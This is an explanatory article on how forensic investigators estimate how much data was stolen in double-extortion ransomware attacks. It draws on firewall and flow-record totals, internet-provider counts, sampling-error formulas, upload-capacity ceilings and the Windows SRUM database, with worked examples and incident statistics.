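# Measuring how much data was stolen in double-extortion ransomware attacks

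## What has to be measured, and what survives when logs are deleted

In a double-extortion ransomware attack, criminals copy an organisation's data before encrypting its systems, then demand payment both to restore the systems and to keep the data private. If the victim refuses, the criminals may publish the data on a leak site, a website where a ransomware group names victims and posts samples or whole sets of stolen files. Hirano and Kobayashi (2025), in *Hypervisor-based Double Extortion Ransomware Detection Method Using Kitsune Network Features*, name Maze as the first ransomware known to have worked this way. They link the method's spread to better backups, which leave organisations with little need for a decryption key but do not stop criminals from publishing stolen data. Some groups now skip the encryption. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that attacks involving only theft and extortion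 grew from around 2% of the financially motivated incidents Google observed in 2020 to more than 15% in 2025.

Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of a network. How much was taken affects the victim's legal duties, the risk to customers and the ransom negotiation, according to IBM, whose X-Force team investigates ransomware attacks. But attackers often delete logs, and many organisations never kept the useful ones, so investigators have to work from the traces that remain. Investigators would face the same problem in establishing whether a thief had copied the weights of an AI model, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and are enough to run it.

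### From entry to ransom note

Hirano and Kobayashi describe the stages of an attack using a leaked manual that the Conti ransomware group wrote for its affiliates, who carry out attacks with the group's software for a share of the proceeds. The attacker looks up the target's revenue, then gets in by phishing, by using login details bought from a broker, or through an internet-facing remote-access service. The attacker then opens a channel from that first machine to an outside server, obtains administrator rights, and scans the internal network to find the file servers and shared folders that hold most of the organisation's documents.

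Attackers often stage the files next, gathering them in one place and compressing them so they are quicker to send. Kroll's *Data Exfiltration in Ransomware Attacks* (2021), a primer for lawyers, describes attackers searching for words such as "confidential" or "accounting" to decide what to take. Some skip staging and copy whole folders directly. Affiliates following the Conti manual upload files to a commercial cloud-storage account with rclone, a legitimate program for copying files to remote storage. They then move the data to one of the group's own servers and search it for items such as the victim's cyber-insurance policy.

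The attacker encrypts the data last, using the domain controller (the server that manages accounts across a Windows network) to run the ransomware on every machine at once, and leaves a ransom note. At any point before then, the attacker may clear logs and delete archives and tools.

In April 2026 Cisco's security research arm, Cisco Talos (2026), responded to a Sinobi ransomware attack that followed this outline closely. The attackers had installed a doctored copy of a remote-management program, which blended in with ordinary administration for about three days. They moved between machines through a service account with a weak password, used rclone to prepare data for removal, and then spread the ransomware across the domain with a logon script.

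### Four questions that people run together

"How much did they take?" can mean at least four things: whether any data left, how many bytes crossed the network, which files they were, and whose information the files contained. An investigator can often answer one of these questions but not the next.

Suppose a small engineering firm finds its file server encrypted on Monday. The attackers email it three genuine payroll sheets that existed only on that server. The firm knows that data was stolen, but it cannot tell whether the attackers took only those three files or millions.

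A week later, the firm's internet provider finds a record of 60 gigabytes going to a cloud-storage company on Saturday night. The firm has no account there. Because the connection was encrypted, the firm knows how much data was sent but not which files. Either of two folders could account for it. One holds design drawings that would compress to about 60 gigabytes, and the other holds scanned letters that are already that size and hardly compress.

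Then a specialist recovers the table of contents of a deleted archive. It lists 41,000 scanned letters with names like "scan_00417.pdf". The listing shows which files the attackers packed, but not whether the archive left the firm's network. The provider's record makes it likely that it did. The firm still doesn't know whose letters they are, so somebody has to open the backup copies and read them.

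In IBM's experience, investigators can often establish how the attacker got in, how they moved around and even how much data left, but the nature of the data usually stays unclear. This is because Windows often has file-level logging switched off by default. Copying tens of thousands of files could produce tens of thousands of log entries, which would take up storage and slow the system. IBM's investigators rarely find this logging switched on at organisations that have not already been through a large theft. A victim that can't tell which files were taken may have to assume that the attackers took everything they could reach, which can mean notifying far more people than the theft affected.

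### Bytes, file sizes and units

The "size" of a theft can mean either transferred bytes or file volume. Transferred bytes are what crossed the network, after any compression and including protocol overhead. File volume is the total size of the stolen files once unpacked. If the engineering firm's 60 gigabytes had been the drawings, the folder might have held 90 gigabytes, compressed to 58, with addressing and control data adding roughly 3% during the transfer. Both 60 and 90 would be correct measures of how much the thieves took. Failed uploads that restart increase transferred bytes further without adding any files.

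Attackers, journalists and forensic investigators seldom specify which of the two they mean, so an attacker's claim of 90 gigabytes and a firewall total of 60 gigabytes may describe the same theft.

The same data can appear to have different sizes because tools use different units. A decimal terabyte is 10^12 bytes, while a binary terabyte, properly called a tebibyte, is 2^40 bytes (1,099,511,627,776), or about 10% more. For gigabytes the gap is about 7%. Disk makers and network companies generally use decimal units. Windows uses binary units but labels them "TB", so it shows a folder of one decimal terabyte as 0.91 TB. An investigator who compares a provider's figure with a Windows folder size without converting will find a false discrepancy of nearly 10%. Network speeds are measured in bits, so they have to be divided by eight to get bytes.

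### How often the logs are missing

The fullest public figures on missing logs come from Sophos, a security company that publishes an annual analysis of the attacks its staff have responded to. Its 2025 analysis, *It takes two*, covers 413 cases from 2024, and logs were missing in 47% of them. The rate was 66% among customers who had not been using Sophos's monitoring service before they called for emergency help, and 39% among those already paying for it. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees made up 84% of the sample, so it provides little evidence about large companies.

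Attackers had cleared the logs in 17% of cases. In 20% the logs were unavailable to the analysts, and in 7% the organisation had not kept them long enough. These figures add up to 44%, so they appear to be shares of all cases, not just those with missing logs. Deliberate deletion therefore accounts for somewhat more than a third of the cases with missing logs. That share used to be higher. Sophos' *Cybercriminals Disabled or Wiped Out Logs in 82% of Attacks* (2023) covers cases from January 2022 to mid-2023. Nearly 42% of them lacked logs, and attackers had disabled or wiped the logs in 82% of those, or about a third of all cases. The drop may be partly due to a difference in the samples, since the older figures come only from incident-response work and exclude monitored customers.

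The next edition, Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, 69% of them from monitored customers. Missing logs were the second most common weakness its staff recorded, between the lack of a second login check (59% of cases) and unprotected machines (29%). Failures to retain logs doubled, largely because many firewalls kept logs for only seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours.

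Cisco Talos found inadequate logging in 42% of its engagements in the second quarter of 2026, up from 18% the quarter before. A swing that large suggests the quarterly figures are noisy, and only about a fifth of the engagements involved ransomware. Some domain controllers kept security logs for only a few hours, some networks had no flow records, and some logs were stored only on the device itself, where the attacker could delete them. In several engagements, Talos could not determine how the attacker got in or how much data was taken.

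### How often responders can confirm a theft

Estimates of how many ransomware attacks involve theft range from under a fifth to more than three quarters, mostly because they differ in who is answering and what standard of proof they apply. Sophos's responders separate confirmed theft from possible theft. Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues (2026), in *Ransomware Under Pressure*, count suspected theft in ransomware cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Sophos's *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) is a survey of victims.

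| Source | Sample | Theft in ransomware attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sophos, 2025 edition | Responders' cases from 2024 | Confirmed in 43%; possible, or staging only, in another 14% |
| Sophos, 2026 edition | Responders' cases, November 2024 to October 2025 | Confirmed in 50%; possible in another 4% |
| Sadayappan and colleagues | Mandiant's ransomware cases from 2025 | Suspected in 77%, up from 57% in 2024 |
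| Sophos, victim survey | 2,158 organisations hit in the previous year | 16% encrypted and stolen; 2% extortion without encryption |

In the 2026 casework, Sophos's staff found neither proof of data theft nor good reason to suspect it in about 46% of ransomware attacks. Some of those attackers surely took nothing, but others may have taken a great deal from networks that kept no record of it. When the staff were unsure whether data had been stolen, a lack of firewall logs was usually part of the reason.

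Mandiant's figure is higher because it uses a looser standard, and probably also because its clients are different, though nobody has separated the two effects. Responders generally see attacks serious enough to need outside help. Unit 42 (2026), the response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, says its more than 750 cases from 2025 involved large organisations whose own security staff had already asked for help.

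If anything, the survey errs the other way, by understating theft. Of the victims whose data the attackers encrypted, 29% also reported theft (16 out of 56 percentage points), but an organisation that never checked for theft, or had no logs to check, would naturally answer that it had lost only access. The respondents also include the 41% who stopped the attack before encryption, many of whom would never have appeared in an incident responder's case files.

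Counting leak-site posts is an unreliable way to measure data theft. Sadayappan and colleagues note that groups usually post only victims who refused to negotiate or broke off talks, and that some groups invent or exaggerate their claims. The posts are also slow to appear. In Sophos's 2026 edition, nearly half of the ransomware cases with confirmed theft had the data made public within 19.5 days. By then, a firewall log that keeps only seven days of records has been overwritten twice.

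Data theft tends to come late in the attack. *It takes two* (Shier, Gunn and Wood, 2025) reports a median of 73 hours from the start of the attack to exfiltration, and only 2.7 hours from exfiltration to detection. The 2026 edition reports 79 hours and 1.9 hours. The second interval ends when someone notices the attack, which may be before any encryption on a monitored network and well after it on an unmonitored one, so it doesn't measure the time between theft and encryption, though it is sometimes quoted that way. It does give a rough idea of how much time is left to save the evidence. If a firewall keeps 24 hours of logs, an organisation that detects the attack two hours after the theft has less than a day to save them.

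### What attackers destroy and what they miss

Attackers mostly destroy evidence on the machines they control: event logs, their own tools, the archives they built for the upload, and the snapshots from which Windows could restore older versions of files. Encryption also does unintended damage. Kroll warns that firewall logs stored on a server inside the network often get encrypted along with everything else. Windows writes an entry when someone clears an event log, but that entry shows only that records once existed.

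Much of the evidence that survives log deletion does so because it was stored on another system. Talos recommends forwarding logs to a separate system because those copies survive both tampering and the rebuilding of the original machine. Internet providers and cloud companies also keep their own records for billing and operations, which an attacker in the customer's network cannot reach.

Clearing the event logs does not necessarily remove other traces that Windows leaves on the compromised machine for purposes unrelated to security, such as speeding up programs or showing users which ones consume the most data. IBM's investigators also look for fragments of file activity in the page file and the hibernation file, where Windows stores the contents of memory, but a restart or a week's delay can erase those fragments. The analysis is also slow, and IBM considers it hard to justify for more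 than a few systems without automation. In one recent case, the attackers had sent data to several cloud services from nearly two dozen machines.

The sources that investigators draw on most are these:

- Firewall logs and flow records (summaries of each network connection, without its content) give destinations, times and byte totals, and an internet provider may hold totals of its own.
- The System Resource Usage Monitor, or SRUM, is a Windows database that records, among other things, how many network bytes each program sent and received.
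- Transfer tools leave uneven traces: in a laboratory test Ndong (2023), in *Legitimate exfiltration tools*, found that one program, GoodSync, logged the name and size of every file it sent, while rclone left at most a configuration file.
- Staged archives, if the attacker forgot them or a specialist can recover them, contain the names and sizes of the files inside.
- Proof files are the sample documents or file lists that attackers send or publish to back up their claim.

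## Totals from firewalls, flow records and internet providers

The most direct way to measure how much data left a network is to count it where the network connects to the internet. Records of these counts are also some of the shortest-lived evidence, and Kroll notes that firewall logs are often among the first things forensic examiners request.

### Which records to save first

Investigators should collect network records roughly in the order in which they expire:

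1. Connections still in progress. The firewall holds their byte counts in working memory, and a restart can erase them. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tells ransomware victims to power devices down only if they cannot disconnect them, because evidence in memory disappears. The same caution makes sense for firewalls.
2. Address assignments. A computer may hold its network address for only a few hours, according to Portland State University's *Network Log Forensics*, a set of course notes. Without a record of who held which address, a log entry may not lead to a machine.
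3. Logs on the firewall itself, which often last only a week or a day. Sophos's own firewalls keep up to 30 days, according to Sophos' *Stopping real-world attacks* (2026).
4. Full packet captures, which are complete copies of the traffic. Few organisations make them. US federal agencies must keep theirs for 72 hours, a compromise between forensic value and storage cost, as Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) explains.
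5. Flow records on a collector, a server that gathers them from routers. The organisation chooses how long to keep them, and disk space usually sets the limit.
6. The internet provider's records. Providers have no common retention period, so the victim should ask on the first day.
7. Data at an outside monitoring service. Sophos keeps 90 days by default and up to a year on request.

Forwarding logs to another server helps only if the ransomware can't reach it, and a log server inside the network is usually an ordinary Windows or Linux machine. Logs on the firewall may not be safe either, because an attacker with administrator rights on it can wipe them. Sophos's staff could confirm which software flaw the attackers had exploited in 52 of the cases in their 2026 edition, and more than two-thirds of those involved the same flaw in SonicWall firewalls.

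If the attackers delete the victim's logs, the internet provider may hold the only intact count of the data that left. The British Library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) reports that Jisc, the Library's internet provider, found that 440 GB had left the Library's network in October 2023. The attackers also deleted logs and destroyed servers. Some providers have flow records, while others have only a graph of average line use. A graph is still enough to calculate a total. For example, an average of 80 megabits per second over five minutes comes to 3 GB. But the provider sees only the customer's public address, so its figures can't identify the machine that sent the data.

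### The time window and the source machines

The next step is to choose the period to search, which starts with the attacker's first known activity and normally ends with encryption. Logs of the first activity are often missing, so it is safer to start too early than to risk losing part of the theft. The investigator later subtracts the ordinary traffic this adds. Attackers had spent a median of five days in the networks of customers who called Sophos for emergency help, and two days in networks Sophos already monitored. A firewall that keeps seven days of logs therefore covers the typical attack, but only if someone saves the logs almost immediately.

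Data theft does not always end when encryption begins. In the 2023 attack on Capita, a British outsourcing company, data kept leaving through the attackers' command channel until the day they deployed the ransomware, according to the ICO's *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice*, a decision by the UK's data-protection regulator. It is worth searching traffic up to the moment someone cut the internet connection, but counting traffic after encryption separately, because backup software that copies changed files will treat every newly encrypted file as changed and may upload huge amounts that look like theft.

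Every log has to be on the same clock. The Portland State notes recommend converting all times to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) before comparing systems, and warn that clocks on unmanaged devices commonly drift by 30 seconds and sometimes by five minutes. A few minutes hardly affect a total covering several days, but a mistaken time zone can move a transfer by hours, enough to put it outside the period being measured or make it look like the nightly backup.

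The investigator then lists the machines that could have sent the data: those the attacker logged on to, those with traces of transfer tools, and the file servers. The list will probably be incomplete, so it is better to total the traffic for every machine and mark the listed ones than to search only their traffic.

Address translation complicates this step. Most organisations give their machines private addresses, which a router or firewall replaces with one public address when traffic leaves the network, so outside records show only the public address. The firewall's own log can link the traffic to a particular machine. Palo Alto Networks' *Traffic Log Fields*, a guide to the company's firewall logs, lists separate fields for the addresses before and after translation. If those logs are gone, the provider's total still applies to the organisation as a whole.

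### Adding up outbound bytes

For each source and destination, the investigator adds up the bytes that went out. The log's general "bytes" field is unsuitable because it combines both directions. Palo Alto Networks also provides "bytes sent", which counts traffic from the client that opened the connection to the server, and "bytes received", which counts traffic from the server to the client. Files uploaded from a compromised server to cloud storage therefore appear under "sent", but files that an attacker downloads by connecting to an internal server from outside appear under "received", so a search of "sent" alone would miss them. The investigator should also exclude connections between two internal machines, or files copied into a staging folder will be counted as data leaving the network.

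Firewalls normally write a record when a connection ends. Palo Alto Networks' *Traffic* explains that the totals are unknown until then, and that administrators rarely log the start of a connection because doing so produces so many entries. An upload that runs from 11 p.m. on Saturday to 4 a.m. on Sunday may therefore appear only as one record at 4 a.m., which a search of Saturday's log entries would miss. Investigators can avoid this by using start and end times to find every connection that overlaps the period they are examining, then checking any that began before it or ended after it. If someone unplugs the firewall during the upload, it may never write the final record.

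Some firewalls also write interim records, which create the opposite problem. Firewalls from Fortinet, another maker, can log long connections every two minutes, with the running total in each record. *Fortigate 6.0.3 Traffic Log Analysis via Syslog Messages* (janderson133, 2018), a user's forum post, describes how a search tool overcounts when it adds these totals together. An hour-long connection produced 30 or more records. If the last showed 8 MB sent and the one before it 7.5 MB, adding just those two would give 15.5 MB, although only 8 MB had been sent.

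The error grows with the length of the transfer. If data leaves at a steady rate and the firewall writes *n* evenly spaced running totals, adding them gives (*n* + 1)/2 times the true amount. For a five-hour upload with 150 records, the sum is about 75 times the true amount, so a theft of 60 GB would look like 4.5 TB. akushwaha, a member of Fortinet's staff, recommends adding only the last record of each session. Session numbers can recur, for example after a restart, so matching on the start time and addresses as well is safer. Fortinet's *Long-lived session handling* also describes separate fields that hold only the increase since the previous record, which an investigator can add instead.

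Other faults make the total too low. On some older Fortinet hardware, a counter stopped counting a connection's packets once a special chip took over, so it could register almost nothing during a large upload. Flow records also go missing in transit, because many routers send them by a method that does not resend lost packets. Palo Alto Networks numbers its log entries in sequence, so a jump from entry 5,000,120 to entry 5,000,870 shows that 749 entries are missing. It doesn't show how much data those entries recorded, and a single missing entry could cover the whole theft. *IPFIX Protocol Specification* (Claise, 2013), the standard for exporting flow records, includes reliability statistics because records can be lost, but they help only if the organisation collected them.

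The best way to check for missing firewall records is to compare their total with an independent one, such as the internet provider's. If the firewall recorded 212 GB for one night and the provider counted 215 GB on the same line, any unrecorded transfer can only have been small. If the provider counted 400 GB, the firewall records are missing nearly half the traffic.

### Removing protocol overhead

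Network byte counts include addressing and control data as well as the files. IANA's *IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Entities*, the official registry of flow-record fields, defines the standard byte count as the Internet Protocol (IP) headers, which hold the addresses used to route traffic, plus everything after them. Analysts can therefore use the header sizes to calculate the overhead.

A full packet on an ordinary network is 1,500 bytes. The IPv4 header takes 20 bytes. The header for TCP, which puts packets in order and resends lost ones, takes another 20, and timestamps usually add 12, leaving 1,448 bytes for data. The flow record therefore exceeds the data by 52/1,448, or 3.6%. Equipment that also counts the Ethernet framing around each packet gives a slightly higher figure.

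| Where the count is taken | Bytes per full packet | Excess over the data |
|---|---|---|
| Flow record, from the IP header onwards | 1,500 | 3.6% |
| Ethernet counter, including the frame's header and checksum | 1,518 | 4.8% |
| Physical line, including the gaps between frames | 1,538 | 6.2% |

An investigator can estimate the data inside a 60 GB flow total by multiplying it by 1,448/1,500, which gives 57.9 GB. Web encryption takes off perhaps another 0.1 or 0.2%. VPN tunnels, the longer IPv6 header and small packets increase the correction, but it generally stays within a few per cent for a bulk upload. The result estimates the size of what the attacker sent, which may be a compressed archive, and still includes any packets the sender had to repeat.

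Firewall makers are not always clear about which headers their byte counts include. Palo Alto Networks, for example, defines "bytes sent" only as the number of bytes in one direction. A sample record in Fortinet's *Log fields for long-live sessions* gives a rough indication of what Fortinet counts. In a two-minute download, the client received about 1.4 MB and sent 10,855 bytes in 205 packets, an average of 53 bytes each. A packet that only acknowledges incoming data consists of 52 bytes of headers, so the firewall appears to count from the IP header onwards, as a flow record does. Where no such example exists, an investigator can upload a file of known size through the same firewall and compare the logged total with the file size.

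The record also shows that ordinary downloads produce outbound traffic, in this case acknowledgements equal to about 0.8% of the data received. At that rate, staff who downloaded 500 GB over a few days would have sent about 4 GB without uploading anything.

### Subtracting normal traffic

Much of the data that leaves a network during an attack is legitimate, and cloud backups are often the largest part. Investigators can subtract the average outbound traffic for comparable periods, such as earlier Saturday nights, but this works much better for individual destinations than for the whole network.

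Suppose the engineering firm whose file server turned up encrypted on Monday has recovered its firewall logs, along with totals for the previous eight Saturday nights:

| Source and destination | Night of the attack | Average of eight earlier Saturdays |
|---|---|---|
| Backup server to the firm's backup company | 148 GB | 147 GB |
| File server to a cloud-storage company the firm does not use | 60 GB | 0 GB |
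| All other outbound traffic | 4 GB | 3 GB |
| Total | 212 GB | 150 GB |

Subtracting one total from the other gives an excess of 62 GB. But the earlier totals varied, with a standard deviation of, say, 12 GB. With only eight nights of data, and assuming roughly normal variation, an ordinary Saturday's total should fall within about 30 GB of the average 95% of the time. The excess could therefore be anything from 32 to 92 GB. Looking at individual destinations gives a much clearer estimate. The file server had never sent anything to that storage company before, so the 60 GB it sent there can be counted directly, regardless of how much the backups vary.

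Stolen data can be harder to distinguish from normal traffic when the attacker uploads it to a cloud service that the victim also uses. The company's routine uploads and the stolen files then go to the same addresses, so the investigator has to separate them by source machine and time. If the firewall keeps only seven days of logs, the investigator also can't compare traffic on the Saturday of a theft with traffic on an earlier Saturday. The internet provider's traffic graphs or old bills may provide a baseline, but only for the network as a whole. Traffic from the weeks after the attack is a poor baseline because rebuilding systems and restoring backups changes it.

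The baseline can also be too high. If the attackers disabled the backup software before it ran, the usual 147 GB never left the network. An investigator who still subtracted it from a night's total of 64 GB would get a negative number and might conclude that nothing was stolen. Checking the baseline against the backup software's job history, which often includes the size of each upload, should reveal this mistake.

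Traffic left after subtracting the baseline still needs an explanation. A transfer is probably theft if it came from a machine the attacker controlled, started soon after the attacker logged on, and went to a destination with no business purpose. The time of day is weaker evidence than it seems. Sophos found that 79% of data theft took place outside business hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays. But those hours make up only 50 of the 168 in a week, so theft at random times would fall outside them 70% of the time. Backups also tend to run at night. Traffic with no clear explanation should be listed separately, not counted as theft or as part of the baseline.

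### How accurate sampled records are

Busy routers often examine only a sample of the packets passing through them. Cloudflare's *Recommended sampling rate* gives 1 in 100 as an example of frequent sampling and 1 in 4,000 as an example of sparse sampling. An investigator estimates the total by multiplying the bytes in the sampled packets by the second number in the rate, so 440 MB of packets sampled at 1 in 1,000 gives an estimate of 440 GB.

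This may seem too crude for evidence, but the error is small for a large transfer. Phaal and Panchen, in *Packet Sampling Basics*, derive it from the binomial distribution, which describes how many successes to expect in a fixed number of independent trials. Suppose a router samples *n* packets, and each has a probability *p* of belonging to the transfer. The number that do belong, *c*, has an expected value of *np* and a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). Dividing the second by the first, and using the observed *c* in place of *np*, gives a relative error of √((1 − *p*)/*c*). About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations, so the error in per cent is

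196 × √((1 − *p*)/*c*), which is at most 196 × √(1/*c*).

Slides from the IETF (2002), the body that develops internet standards, present the simpler formula as an upper limit. In Phaal and Panchen's example, a router samples 2,500 packets out of a million, and 1,000 of the sampled packets carry voice calls. The best estimate is 400,000 voice packets, with a 95% range of 381,000 to 419,000. That is an error of 4.8%, while the simpler formula gives about 6%.

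The error depends on the number of sampled packets from the transfer, not on the share of traffic the router examined. A transfer of 440 GB in 1,400-byte packets contains about 314 million packets. Sampling 1 in 1,000 captures about 314,000 of them, and 196 × √(1/314,000) is 0.35%, or roughly 1.5 GB. At 1 in 4,000 the error doubles to 0.7%, which is still smaller than the correction for headers. The same formula gives very different results for small thefts:

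| Data sent in 1,400-byte packets | Packets sampled at 1 in 1,000 | 95% error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MB | 7 | about 73% |
| 100 MB | 71 | 23% |
| 1 GB | 714 | 7.3% |
| 60 GB | 42,857 | 0.9% |
| 440 GB | 314,286 | 0.35% |

With only seven samples, the formula is a rough guide. A few stolen documents could pass through such a router without appearing in its records.

Strictly speaking, the formula gives the error in the number of packets. Sachs and Raz (2025) note in *VPC Flow Logs*, a guide to Google's cloud network records, that the error in bytes is larger if packet sizes vary. When every packet has the same chance of selection, the percentage error in bytes is about 196 × √((1 + CV²)/*c*), where CV is the standard deviation of the packet sizes divided by their mean. Bulk uploads consist mostly of full packets, so CV is small. Even if half the packets were 1,500 bytes and half were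 52, the error in the 440 GB example would rise only to about 0.5%.

Mistakes in handling the records can cause far larger errors. Some systems, including Google's, already scale up their counts, so an investigator who multiplies them by the sampling rate again will overstate the theft many times. With raw router records, using a rate of 1 in 2,000 when the router was set to 1 in 1,000 doubles the estimate. The rate may have changed since the attack, so the investigator needs the router's settings from that date. The calculation also assumes that the router selects packets at random. A router that takes exactly every thousandth packet could give a biased result if the traffic repeats in a regular pattern.

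Google's system first samples packets, and customers can choose a second stage that discards a share of the finished records. Sachs and Raz suggest allowing for this by reducing the packet count in proportion. That may understate the error for a single large upload, because each discarded record can represent many packets. If an upload filled 3,600 equal records and the system discarded half of them at random, the error from this stage alone would be about 3%.

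### What the line could have carried

An investigator with no usable logs can still calculate the most data that could have been stolen, by multiplying the upload speed in bits per second by the time in seconds and dividing by eight. Capita's attackers took about 973 GB from 30 March 2023 and began deploying ransomware soon after midnight on 31 March. Moving that much data in 24 hours requires an average of 90 megabits per second (973 × 10⁹ × 8 ÷ 86,400). A line with an upload speed of 50 megabits per second could have carried at most 540 GB in the same time, including about 6% for headers and gaps between packets.

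The calculation is most useful for testing an attacker's claim. Suppose the engineering firm can upload at 40 megabits per second and its attackers had 60 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning. They could have taken at most 1.08 TB over that connection. If they claim 3 TB, they must be exaggerating, be counting the files' size before compression, or have used another route. Compression would have had to shrink the files to about a third of their size, which is unlikely if most of them are scanned letters.

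The advertised speed of an office connection may be its download speed, and uploads are often much slower. Contracts can also permit short bursts above the normal rate, so the physical speed of the connection is the safer figure unless the provider confirms a firm limit. A second internet line adds its own capacity. Even a correct ceiling is a poor estimate of what the attackers took, since a fast line could carry many times more data than the victim had. The ceiling is tighter if other evidence shows when the upload ran. For example, a ten-hour upload at 40 megabits per second could carry at most 180 GB.

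### What the totals leave out

Byte counts do not give file names or contents. A full packet capture seldom helps much, because most uploads are encrypted. US rules do not require federal agencies to decrypt this traffic, and agencies that do not fully inspect it need to log only its metadata.

A firewall also counts only what passes through it. A branch office may have its own internet connection, and a laptop at an employee's home may send files without using the company network. Someone inside the building can copy files to a portable disk or send them over a phone's mobile connection. If complete firewall records show no unusual traffic, the investigator can rule out a large transfer through that firewall during the period they cover.

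Cloud services leave a particularly large gap in these totals. When an attacker signs in to a company's online document store and downloads files, the data goes straight from the provider to the attacker and never crosses the company's firewall. The evidence is in the provider's audit logs, which can also identify the individual files. Salour, Mirza and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic Artifacts Play Legal Role in Cyber Incident Response*, give the standard retention period for these logs as 90 days for Microsoft's service and six months for Google's.

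## Byte counts per program from the Windows SRUM database

SRUM, the Windows database of resource use, can often tie an upload to a particular program, whereas a firewall log can tie it only to a computer. It has been part of Windows since Windows 8, runs by default, and tracks processor time and power as well as network traffic. Cohen (2019), in *Digging into the System Resource Usage Monitor (SRUM)*, traces the figures on Task Manager's "App history" tab to this database.

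Few investigators knew about SRUM before Yogesh Khatri of Champlain College described its forensic uses in 2015, according to *Evidence of Execution* (2026), a guide for examiners. Task Manager has a button for deleting usage history, but in the guide's tests the button did not immediately remove the records from the database. An attacker with administrator rights could still stop the service and delete the database file.

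### What one row contains

The database is a single file, SRUDB.dat, in the folder C:\Windows\System32\sru. It has a separate table for each kind of measurement. The one that matters most here is the Network Data Usage table, which some tools list only by its identifier, beginning 973F5D5C. Each row covers roughly an hour of one program's traffic, for one user on one network interface, and contains:

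- the time when Windows wrote the row
- a number for the program, which a second table translates into the full path of the program file
- a number for the user account, translated the same way
- the type of interface, such as wired or wireless, and the network it was connected to
- bytes sent and bytes received.

The row has no file names. It also has no destination address, as the column list in Binalyze's *Parse SRUM Network Usage* confirms, so it can't show whether the data went to a cloud-storage company or to another computer on the local network.

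SRUM covers one gap in firewall totals because it records how many bytes a laptop sends, and over which network, even when the laptop is on an employee's home wireless network.

### Reading the database

The procedure has five steps:

1. Copy the files. Windows locks SRUDB.dat while it is running, so the investigator needs a disk image or a tool that reads the disk directly. It is best to take the whole sru folder, because the latest changes may still be in log files next to the database. The investigator also needs the SOFTWARE registry hive, a file of Windows settings that helps to identify the tables and networks.
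2. Check whether Windows closed the database properly. The command `esentutl /mh SRUDB.dat` displays its state. After a ransomware attack the state is often "dirty", meaning that Windows left the database open.
3. Repair a copy. Zimmerman, in *SrumECmd*, the instructions for a free SRUM reader, gives two commands: `esentutl /r sru /i`, which replays the log files, and then `esentutl /p SRUDB.dat`, which repairs what is left. The second can discard damaged parts of the database, so it makes sense to check the state again before running it. *Evidence of Execution* recommends doing the repair on the same version and build of Windows as the original machine.
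4. Convert the tables into something readable. SrumECmd produces text files that open in a spreadsheet. SRUM-DUMP, which its developer Mark Baggett demonstrates for the SANS Internet Storm Center with an invented case of malware stealing company data, produces a spreadsheet directly.
5. Select the rows for the period of the attack, group them by program, user and interface, and add up the bytes sent. Velociraptor, a tool for collecting evidence from many computers at once, has a ready-made query for this.

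Skipping the third step can lose data without warning. OpenText's *SRUM Database Parser*, for example, reads only the main database file, not the logs.

Suppose the engineering firm's file server is really an ordinary Windows 11 PC that shares its folders with the office. The attackers copied rclone onto it and renamed it svchelper.exe. An investigator who didn't know that name could still find the program by sorting the weekend's totals, because nothing else on the PC sent nearly as much. It has six rows, all for the same user account and the wired interface:

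| Time written | Period covered | Bytes sent | Bytes received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 23:12 | 22:12 to 23:12 | 2.3 GB | 0.02 GB |
| Sunday 00:12 | 23:12 to 00:12 | 12.4 GB | 0.10 GB |
| Sunday 01:12 | 00:12 to 01:12 | 11.8 GB | 0.09 GB |
| Sunday 02:12 | 01:12 to 02:12 | 12.1 GB | 0.10 GB |
| Sunday 03:12 | 02:12 to 03:12 | 11.7 GB | 0.09 GB |
| Sunday 04:12 | 03:12 to 04:12 | 9.7 GB | 0.08 GB |

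The program's total is 60.0 GB in transferred bytes.

The time in each row is when Windows wrote it, and the row covers everything since the previous write. The upload ran from 23:00 to 04:00, but an investigator couldn't tell this from the rows alone. The first row shows only that the program sent 2.3 GB at some point between 22:12 and 23:12. An investigator who selected only rows stamped between 23:00 and 04:00 would miss the last row and get 50.3 GB, so the selection should always include the first row written after the period ends. Parsers generally show these times in UTC.

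### Which versions of Windows count network traffic

Desktop versions of Windows have counted traffic per program since Windows 8. Server versions apparently do not, which is a serious limitation because ransomware groups often steal data from file servers. Microsoft does not seem to have published a list of the versions that keep these counts, so the evidence about server versions is indirect.

The driver ndu.sys (Network Data Usage) counts the bytes, and a companion file passes the results to SRUM. NirSoft's *Windows 8 DLL File Information* gives Microsoft's description of that file as the "Network Statistics Provider" for the SRUM service. winevt-kb's *Microsoft-Windows-Ndu*, part of a catalogue of Windows event-logging components, lists the driver on Windows 8, 8.1, 10 and 11 but on no server edition. The catalogue does cover servers, as its *Microsoft-Windows-Network-DataUsage* entry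 lists a related component on Windows Server 2016 and 2019.

A disk image from a Windows Server 2022 machine fits this pattern. Flip Forensics' *Case 2026-02-18 21:02:13* (2026) is an automated report, written with the AI model Claude, on a domain controller hit by Petya-type ransomware. The case is probably a training exercise, because the network's name ends in example.com. The row numbers in SRUM's table of program activity ran to nearly 74,000, but the network table was empty, which the report treats as a possible sign of tampering. A simpler explanation is that the server never counted network traffic.

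Data could still have left the server even though the table was empty. A browser record on the server showed nine visits to a folder on an outside file-transfer server, and someone had deleted a 0.65 GB archive called share.zip from the desktop.

Some servers may not have the database. In the notes *SRUM (System Resource Usage Monitor)*, a practitioner reports being unable to find it on Windows Server 2016.

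Where a server does have SRUM's table of program activity, the table can show that a transfer program ran and in which hour, which narrows the search of the firewall logs. The table also counts the bytes each program read from disk. These counts are an uncertain substitute for network bytes, even though a program has to read a file before sending it. *Evidence of Execution* warns that nobody has yet shown the counts to be reliable in all situations, and according to the source code of Plaso, an open-source forensic tool, the meaning of some values in the table is undocumented.

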